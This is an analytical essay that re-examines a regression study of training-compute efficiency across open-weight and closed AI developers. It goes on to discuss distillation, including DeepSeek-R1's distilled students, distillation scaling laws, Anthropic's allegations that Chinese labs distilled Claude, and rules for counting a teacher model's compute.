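The effect for the last period, from July 2024, is 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. That makes a factor of 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times the compute to get the same score. (This is about 3.5x a year, within the range of other estimates of industry-wide progress.)

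The differences between developers are larger. The most efficient developer gets 61 times as much from its compute as the baseline, a group of small developers. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for release period. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a mathematics benchmark, that ratio rose to 186, which suggests that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

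Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds and the developer explains 14%. Nearly half of the variation is residual. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because 770 of the leaderboard models build on 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues used the base model's token count when a fine-tuned model had none of its own.

### Developer effects as compute factors

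The table shows the study's developer effects converted into compute factors. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Mostly | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | open-weight | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | open-weight | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
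| Google | both | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0–19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | open-weight | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2.3–22 |
| Anthropic | closed | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | closed | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | closed | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| 01.AI | open-weight | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
| Microsoft | open-weight | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| NVIDIA | open-weight | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41–92 |

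The intervals for the three closed developers run from a fifth of the baseline's training efficiency to several hundred times it, so their rank among the developers in the table is uncertain. The table's central estimates put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ahead of all five.

These intervals are probably so wide because the closed models used far more training compute than the baseline group's. Estimating OpenAI's efficiency requires predicting what a small developer would have scored with OpenAI's compute, and the slope used for that prediction has a standard error of 0.192. If OpenAI's models typically used 3.5 orders of magnitude more compute, the slope alone contributes an error of 0.67, nearly all of the 0.692 in the table.

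OpenAI's effect exceeds DeepSeek's by 0.523, a factor of 4.6 in compute. The standard error of this difference is 0.73 if the errors in the two effects are independent. They probably aren't, since both depend on the same slope, and Mertens and colleagues don't publish the correlation. But even if the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 0.692 − 0.224 = 0.468. The difference would then be 1.1 times its standard error, and the usual test requires about twice. The same calculation gives at most 1.2 for any pairing of a closed developer with an open-weight one in the table, so the regression doesn't establish a difference in either direction.

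The published standard errors are also too small. Mertens and colleagues cluster them by developer, and in a regression where each developer has its own effect, that calculation leaves out the scatter of a developer's models around its average. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, a 41x spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles means that a typical model differs from its developer's average by a factor of about 4. For a developer with four models in the data, this scatter alone makes the average uncertain by about a factor of 2.

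A separate regression on the 61 largest models from the major developers comes closest to showing an advantage for closed developers. xAI appears 52 times as efficient as Meta, and the difference is 2.4 times its standard error if the errors are independent. A gap this large is hard to believe. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not considered much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacks its rivals' algorithmic improvements. The gap more likely comes from the compute figures that Mertens and colleagues used for closed models.

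### Where the closed models' compute comes from

For 16 models whose developers did not disclose N and D, Mertens and colleagues used figures from the *Models Table*, a list of over 700 models kept by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain, but they preferred using them to leaving out the most important models.

According to Thompson (2026), the estimates draw on prices, chip supply, rumours, private conversations with developers and jumps in benchmark scores. One of those benchmarks is MMLU-Pro, which the regression is used to explain. If a closed model's size was guessed partly from its MMLU-Pro score, size will predict that score better than it should, and the regression will overstate the effect of scale.

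Thompson says a figure of 2 trillion parameters means 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion, but published figures for the same model can differ by more than that. The *Models Table* lists GPT-5 at 300 billion parameters, while Thompson estimates 3 trillion. He considers Grok-3 his clearest success because his estimate of 3 trillion matched what Elon Musk later disclosed, but the table lists it at 928 billion.

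Another problem is that the *Models Table* lists total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, whereas the 6ND formula uses only active parameters. If most of the closed models are mixtures of experts, using the total overstates their compute by several times and makes their developers look less efficient than they are.

### How much scale explains at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from training compute. It rests largely on one comparison, between the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divide this gain as follows:

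| Source of the gain | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Particular to the two models | −1.3 |

Scale alone would more than explain the improvement, and GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. Both conclusions depend on the study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 of 10^27.6 (4.0 × 10²⁷) FLOP.

That figure is almost certainly much too high. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, such a run would have cost about $5.6 billion, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI's own figure, imputed from benchmarks, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times lower.

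Using total instead of active parameters probably explains most of the excess. The *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters, so 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP implies about 120 trillion training tokens. Interconnects' newsletter essay *GPT-4.5*, quoted by the blogger lennxa in *GPT-4.5*, gives a guess of 5 to 7 trillion total parameters but only about 600 billion active ones. With 600 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens, 6ND gives 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the essay, its size estimates use no leaked information and have big error bars.

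Several estimates are close to that level. By the same guess, GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article, suggests that GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much as GPT-4o, based on a remark by OpenAI about "every new order of magnitude of compute". Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, that would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The next table shows the contribution of scale recalculated for each estimate, with the slope and the other effects held fixed. The last column shows the remainder attributed to the two models themselves.

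| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Basis | Gain from scale | Share of the 2.5 | Particular to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁷ | Mertens and colleagues | 2.9 | 115% | −1.3 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's capability-index data | 2.1 | 83% | −0.5 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ | middle of Epoch AI's hardware ranges | 2.0 | 78% | −0.4 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | ten times GPT-4 | 1.9 | 75% | −0.3 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's imputation from scores | 1.5 | 59% | +0.1 |

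The imputed figure cuts scale's part of the gain roughly in half, from 2.9 to 1.5, but it isn't a fair test because Epoch AI's imputation makes any model look typical. The hardware evidence is better: the ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and training duration give 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and scale then explains 68% to 89% of the gain. Scale is still the largest part of the gain, even though the study's figure for GPT-4.5 is about ten times too high.

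The choice of slope is a more serious problem. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, compared with 1.096 among the 61 smaller ones. A comparison between frontier models should arguably use the larger group's slope. With that slope and training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scale explains about 1.3 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds, or half. But that slope may be too low, because random errors in compute flatten a fitted line and the larger group contains the guessed compute figures. A reasonable range for scale's share of this gain is half to nine-tenths.

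The difference in slope also casts doubt on using one compute factor for each developer, because a single factor ignores the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. Microsoft's factor of 61, which comes mainly from small models, may not apply to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that compute factors were about 6.6 points lower for developers whose models were ten times larger, though the result isn't statistically significant.

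### The replication without guessed figures

To check that the guesses weren't driving the results, Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 models from the *Models Table* and repeated the analysis on the remaining 793. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with an adjusted score of 73.2%. They again conclude that scale is the main source of progress at the frontier, contributing 1.5 log-odds.

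But the replication puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP because it uses total instead of active parameters in the 6ND formula. V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With that figure, scale contributes about 0.5.

The published table for this comparison also has an arithmetic problem. Its four parts add up to 1.2, but the stated total is 2.5, which may have been copied from the GPT-4.5 comparison, and the scores imply a gain of 1.8. If 1.8 is right, scale accounts for about a quarter of the gain instead of most of it. Shared progress contributes 0.7, and the remaining 0.7 or so comes from DeepSeek's methods and from V3 itself. In compute terms, V3 is about seven times as efficient as Llama 2 70B after accounting for shared progress. With the overstated compute, it looks only about a third as efficient.

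DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 in the main regression is therefore probably too low, and the same may be true of any developer with many sparse models. Correcting the dataset would also change the slope, so the published results aren't enough to calculate the right factor.

Even with correct figures, the replication could only show how much open-weight models gained from scale. It couldn't be used to compare open-weight with closed developers, because the *Models Table* was the only source Mertens and colleagues knew of for the compute of large closed models.

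### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

Comparing two models with similar scores avoids having to fit one slope to hundreds of models. The best-known pair is DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training compute was 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both figures are right, R1 took a tenth as much training compute as o1.

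The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. GPT-4o's compute is itself estimated from its benchmark scores, so the tenfold ratio compares DeepSeek with the reference models and provides almost no information about OpenAI. If OpenAI was three times as efficient as the reference models, o1 took about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the ratio is closer to 3.

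In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and assumed that the o-series models added 1% to 30% of their base models' compute. Applying these figures to o1 alone gives a total of 1.0 to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. R1's reinforcement learning added very little to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its base model, so o1 took between 3 and 20 times as much training compute as R1.

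It isn't certain that GPT-4o took more compute to train than R1. Thompson lists GPT-4o at 200 billion total parameters and 20 trillion tokens, with no figure for active parameters. If the model is dense, it took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much as R1. If it is as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, it took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as R1. Only OpenAI knows how sparse GPT-4o is, but Epoch AI's range makes the second case unlikely.

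Release timing explains part of any difference. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after GPT-4o. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3x to 10x a year, it would fall by a factor of 2 to 4 in seven months. Adjusting for this would reduce a tenfold advantage to between 2.6x and 5x, without accounting for any benefit from training on text written by stronger models.

### Pairs from 2026

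For a more recent pair, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can be compared with either GPT-5 or Grok 4, closed models from the previous summer. The three models score within three points of each other on Epoch AI's capability index, but even these small differences have to be converted into compute before the models are compared. Based on the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's models, ten times the compute is worth about 9 points on the published index.

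| Closed model | Its compute relative to K2.5's | Adjustment for scores | K2.5's apparent efficiency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11x | K2.5 is 1.8 points behind, worth 1.6x | 7x |
| Grok 4 | 86x | K2.5 is 0.8 points ahead, worth 1.2x | 106x |

By the same method, GPT-5 was about 15 times as efficient as Grok 4, which was released only a month earlier. These two closed models differ more than K2.5 and GPT-5 do. Using Grok 4 to represent closed models would make open-weight developers look vastly more efficient, mainly because xAI used a lot of compute for a modest result.

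The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative but still weak. K2.5 came out nearly six months later, so progress in training methods explains perhaps a factor of 2 to 4 of its apparent sevenfold advantage, leaving a factor of 2 to 3. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute may be off by a factor of 30, so the remaining advantage could easily be zero or belong to GPT-5.

Among models released at the same time in 2026, only the open-weight ones have usable figures for estimating training compute. Thompson lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 32 billion and 30.5 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. By 6ND, training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5.9 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.6. The models came out in the same month and have almost the same GPQA scores (90.1% and 90.5%), so Moonshot AI seems to have used compute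 somewhat more efficiently, judging by that test. For closed models from the same period, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Thompson gives a total size of about 5 trillion parameters but not the active parameters or training tokens that 6ND requires.

### Which models get compared

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because judging them by training compute alone would make them look unfairly efficient. With these models included, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale, though scale still contributes the most. The exclusion omits the period's largest known efficiency gain, a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute from reasoning techniques. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

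A closed developer made this breakthrough, so the closed side probably had a large advantage in capability per FLOP, but only briefly. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and Epoch AI's essay reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A regression that ends in March 2025 and omits reasoning models can't show which side gained more from the change, and most of the leading models released since then are reasoning models.

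The open-weight models in matched pairs are also selected for success. A developer with little compute attracts attention only if its model is unusually good for the compute used. If such a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a mediocre model, nobody compares it with GPT-5, so it is left out of the matched pairs.

The effect can be large even if both sides are equally efficient on average. Suppose that each training run's efficiency varies by a typical factor of 4, as the spread within developers suggests. If ten open-weight developers each train one model with the same compute, the best of the ten will on average be about 8 times as efficient as a typical run. If only three closed developers train large models, the best of the three will be about 3 times as efficient as a typical run. Comparing the best on each side would make open-weight developers look nearly three times as efficient,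 solely because there are more of them. (The real effect may be smaller, because the spread includes fine-tuned and specialised models, which probably vary more than flagship ones.)

The regression includes hundreds of ordinary models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It estimates a separate effect only for developers that had either more than three models in the data and at least one that scored above 30%, or a well-known, high-performing model. All ten of these developers came out more efficient than the small developers in the baseline.

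Closed developers can hide their failures too, by never releasing them. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and xAI released Grok 4 even though their capabilities were disappointing for the compute used to train them, and both models continued to receive attention because of the companies behind them. An equally inefficient model from an unknown developer would probably be left out of comparisons.

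## Distillation and the compute of the teacher model

DeepSeek turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model by training it on R1's fine-tuning data, most of which a partly trained R1 had written. The fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute that Alibaba had used for pre-training. The resulting model solves 72.6% of AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. Its training compute does not include any of R1's, although R1 supplied most of what it learned during fine-tuning. If other open-weight developers have trained on the outputs of closed models, the compute totals for their models also omit a contribution from the closed models they are compared with.

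### Token probabilities and generated text

In its original sense, distillation means training on a teacher's token probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "She poured the tea into the", a teacher might give "cup" 70%, "pot" 15% and "mug" 10%. In ordinary training, the student sees only the token that actually came next, and its loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave that token. In distillation, it has to match all the teacher's probabilities at once:

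loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the student learns from a single example that "mug" was a reasonable choice and "carburettor" wasn't.

In the second, simpler form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. Epoch AI notes that this is a loose use of the word "distillation", but it's now the usual one.

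Developers can train a student model on both a teacher's text and its token probabilities. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba does this in two steps. Alibaba first trains a small model on text from larger ones. The small model then writes its own answers, and Alibaba adjusts it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. The second step is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on its own answers.

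A closed model's interface returns text, so anyone with an account can train another model on it. Some interfaces also return probabilities, but usually only for the few most likely tokens, and matching them directly requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way. Distilling from full probabilities is therefore practical mainly for developers whose teacher is their own model or an open-weight one. Even the text may be incomplete, since closed developers often hide or shorten a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

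A closed model can also help by grading the student model's answers during reinforcement learning or by creating the tasks, even if it doesn't write any text for the student to imitate.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned the students only on text generated by R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes, although Epoch AI's essay says they were trained on R1's token probabilities. Using only text makes the experiment more relevant to closed teachers, because someone with access only to a text interface could have done the same if it showed the reasoning.

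The table gives the percentage of problems solved by R1 and the four students that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The last row is for a separate 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, without R1's text.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
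| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smaller students stay close to R1 on MATH but fall far behind on the other benchmarks. On GPQA, the smallest, with 1.5B parameters, scores only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B and 7B students had an advantage on MATH because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

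Distillation also beat reinforcement learning on all four tests, and it used less compute. For the 32B student, two or three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The reinforcement learning ran for over 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. If the answers averaged 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, it took 0.7 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, three to eight times as much as the fine-tuning.

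The last row also suggests that nearly all the improvement on MATH was possible without R1 as a teacher. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the Qwen2.5-32B base model 57.7% on MATH and 48.0% on GPQA. Distillation raised those scores by roughly 37 and 14 points, while reinforcement learning alone raised them by roughly 34 and 7. These gains are approximate because the test conditions differed. The measured compute savings from distillation look enormous on MATH partly because the comparison is with models that had no reasoning training.

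The base model may have already learned from other models' reasoning, since chatbot text is common on the web. DeepSeek says that some pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it didn't include them on purpose. To rule out this exposure as the explanation, it ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI announced o1. The model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. So a model can learn to reason without training on another reasoning model's output, though 22.3% is well below the 55.5% of the distilled 7B student.

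### Qwen3 and the value of a signal for every token

Alibaba compared distillation and reinforcement learning more directly on its Qwen3-8B model. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought the model to 74.4% on AIME, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought it to 67.6%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same figures and explains the difference by how much information the training signal contains. Reinforcement learning assigns one number to a whole answer, regardless of its length, while on-policy distillation gives the student a signal for every token, which indicates roughly where a solution went wrong.

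On-policy distillation saves compute because it needs far fewer tokens than reinforcement learning, although it uses more compute per token. It takes the same steps as reinforcement learning, except that the teacher replaces the reference model. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a teacher with 22 billion active parameters, as in Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, distillation uses 108 billion FLOP per token, compared with about 80 billion for reinforcement learning.

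The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which itself needed reinforcement learning. Alibaba can spread the teacher's training compute over several small models. A developer who had no teacher and wanted only one small reasoning model would have to count all of that compute toward the one model, which would change the result of the comparison.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

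In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out when distillation is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning from the teachers' token probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students, even if one is much larger. Improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which it makes the student worse, because a small model can't imitate the better teacher well enough. They call this the capacity gap.

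"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports as its main result that, if the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training on the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does as well. If the developer has to train the teacher too and uses it for only one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only when someone else has trained the teacher or the developer has other uses for it.

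An open-weight developer with access to a closed model is in the favourable position because the closed developer has already paid to train the teacher. The result may even understate the benefit. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students on different parts of the same public dataset, so the teacher had learned nothing that the student couldn't have learned from similar text. A closed frontier model has learned from private data and long reinforcement learning that its competitors can't buy. However, these experiments measured how well small models predict web text, which is very different from reasoning or coding.

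### How large the saving is

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a developer get close to frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. If that's right, a tenfold gap in training compute might amount to a two- to fivefold gap in effective compute.

Epoch AI relied on two examples besides R1's students. Olmo 3, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was one part of Ai2's method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed to Olmo 3. Another developer with a better teacher could save more. The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only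 about 56% of the time, although the mini models do clearly worse on tests of factual recall.

In these examples, Olmo 3 saved tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and Epoch AI says it doesn't know exactly how either saving translates into compute. R1's 32B student saved almost no compute, since its pre-training took about as much as R1's.

Epoch AI also has reasons to think that distillation can't close the gap:

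- Capabilities fade as the student shrinks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.
- Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and weaker elsewhere.
- Closed developers can keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.
- Learning to reason in many different settings probably still takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

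Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's Olmo models, thinks that constant distillation from the strongest closed models explains a large part of how open-weight developers keep up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). The Qwen3 result complicates the second claim, because distillation replaced much of the reinforcement learning there. But that method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which outsiders can't get in full from a closed model.

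### What Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial access from China.

Comparing these volumes with R1's fine-tuning data requires knowing the length of an exchange. Epoch AI uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens.

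| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, at 10,000 each | Relative to R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.3x |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8x |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 30x |

The three cases differ greatly in volume. Lambert thinks that data on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. This seems plausible, since 4.3 billion tokens were enough for the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek's alleged volume is small for direct training, but Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would get around the hiding of Claude's original reasoning. Such uses might be worth more per exchange than direct training on Claude's answers.

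At $15 per million tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 billion tokens would cost about $2 million. If the allegation is true, even the largest of the three campaigns cost far less than the roughly $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all three companies and used the same announcement to argue for chip export controls.

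Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Liu (2026) says in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, a CNN report on Anthropic's announcement, that CNN asked all three companies for comment, but the report includes no replies. DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's memo either. The closest it had come to a response was its remark about OpenAI's answers in V3's web data, which predates the memo and concerns only pre-training.

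### Later accusations

The accusations have since multiplied. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, cited researchers who said the evidence was lacking, and some who pointed to K3's own technical innovations. By October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes adds that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI.

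Proof that a company collected Claude's outputs wouldn't show how much they improved its models. Measuring that would take an experiment like DeepSeek's, with one model trained on the outputs and another without them, and only the accused companies could run it. Outsiders have tried to trace a model's ancestry from the words it overuses. Epoch AI mentions one such analysis, in which DeepSeek seemed to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch isn't sure how much weight to give the analysis, partly because there are also suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on text from DeepSeek's.

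The allegations offer another explanation for efficient open-weight models. After allowing for its later release, Kimi K2.5 looked two or three times as efficient as GPT-5. A several-fold gain from distillation would be enough to account for the difference. Anthropic doesn't name the models that Moonshot AI trained on Claude's outputs, so this is only a possibility for K2.5.

### Four ways to count the teacher

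How much compute should a distilled model's total include for its teacher? Busbridge and colleagues needed an answer in order to compare distillation with ordinary training, and they wrote the total as

total = student's training + a × teacher's inference + b × teacher's training

where a and b are numbers from 0 to 1. The choice of a and b is a question of accounting, and four choices cover most of what people might want:

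- **None** (a = 0, b = 0). Only the student's own training counts.
- **Generation only** (a = 1, b = 0). The compute used to write or score the training text counts too.
- **A share** (a = 1, b between 0 and 1). Each model that benefits from the teacher takes part of the teacher's training compute.
- **All** (a = 1, b = 1). The student's total includes everything that went into the teacher.

Pre-training R1's 32B student model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens), and fine-tuning it took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the fine-tuning samples with R1 took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a few times that if discarded answers are included. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One way to assign the student a share of that compute is to divide it equally among seven models, R1 and its six students.

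If the teacher had instead been a closed model with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generating the same number of tokens would have taken 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table gives the student's total in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | R1 as teacher | Closed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Generation only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A seventh of the teacher's training | 4.0 | 18 |
| All | 7.5 | 103 |

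Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs makes no visible difference to the student's total, even with the larger teacher. The same holds for the alleged distillation campaigns. If Claude had 400 billion active parameters, writing 34 billion tokens for Moonshot AI would have taken 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.5% of Kimi K2.5's training compute. Counting the closed teacher's training compute, however, multiplies the student's total by 30.

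The rule that counts a share of the teacher's training compute is the hardest to apply. A share of one seventh makes some sense for R1, whose developer published six students. But a closed model may have thousands of customers, and its training compute could just as reasonably be divided by the number of tokens it generates. If it generates 10¹⁵ tokens for all its users, the student's 4.3 billion tokens account for 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of its training, and the total returns to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods are both reasonable, but their totals differ by a factor of five. Outsiders couldn't calculate the second because developers rarely publish how much text their models generate.

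### Which rule answers which question

An estimate of the resources needed to make another such model should include the teacher's compute for generating answers but not for training, because anyone repeating DeepSeek's work can download R1. Strictly, it should also include the compute for discarded answers. With a closed teacher, the developer pays per token and doesn't need to know the FLOP. At $15 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $65,000. The rule's weakness is that it assumes continued access to the teacher. If Anthropic succeeds in blocking distillation, replication will become much more expensive for anyone who hasn't yet collected the data.

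An estimate of all the computation needed for a model to exist should include its teacher's training. But as with shared synthetic data, adding up these estimates for R1's six students would count R1's training compute six times (24 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Assigning each student a share of R1's compute avoids this, as long as the shares add up to one.

A rule that counts all of the teacher's compute has no natural stopping point. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. Adding the compute of one of those models, say GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would make V3's total more than seven times as large. Almost every recent model was trained on some text from earlier models, so a strict version of the rule would add GPT-4's compute to nearly all of them.

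Governments that restrict chip exports want to know what a developer could do if it lost access to closed models. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes such a developer look more self-sufficient than it is. Including all of it makes the developer look less self-sufficient than it is, because it could replace at least part of the teacher's contribution by other means. For example, Qwen2.5-32B reached 55.0% on GPQA with about 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning and no teacher, compared with 62.1% after distillation. The compute needed to close that gap without a teacher would measure DeepSeek's dependence on the teacher much better than the compute for R1's whole training run, but nobody has published that figure.

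There is a strong case for leaving out the teacher's training compute when measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models. If it is counted in full, a student's total always exceeds its teacher's. An open-weight model distilled from the best closed model would then lead on compute, however weak it was, and the gap would disappear only because of the counting rule. It would also be unfair to count teachers' training on only one side. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and Meta distilled some Llama 4 models from a much larger model that was still in training.

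Leaving out the teacher's compute can mislead readers, who may see 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP next to Kimi K2.5 and conclude that this much compute is enough to build such a model from scratch. The best remedy is to leave the student's total unchanged and separately report the teacher's name and estimated compute wherever the developer has disclosed them.

### What the law counts

Regulators have chosen different rules. The European Commission's guidelines in effect count only the compute used to generate the synthetic data, not the compute used to train the teacher, with an exception for publicly accessible data. This rule works well for text from a developer's own models, but a developer that used a closed competitor's model would have to guess that model's size. A wrong guess would seldom matter, because generation adds so little to the total compute.

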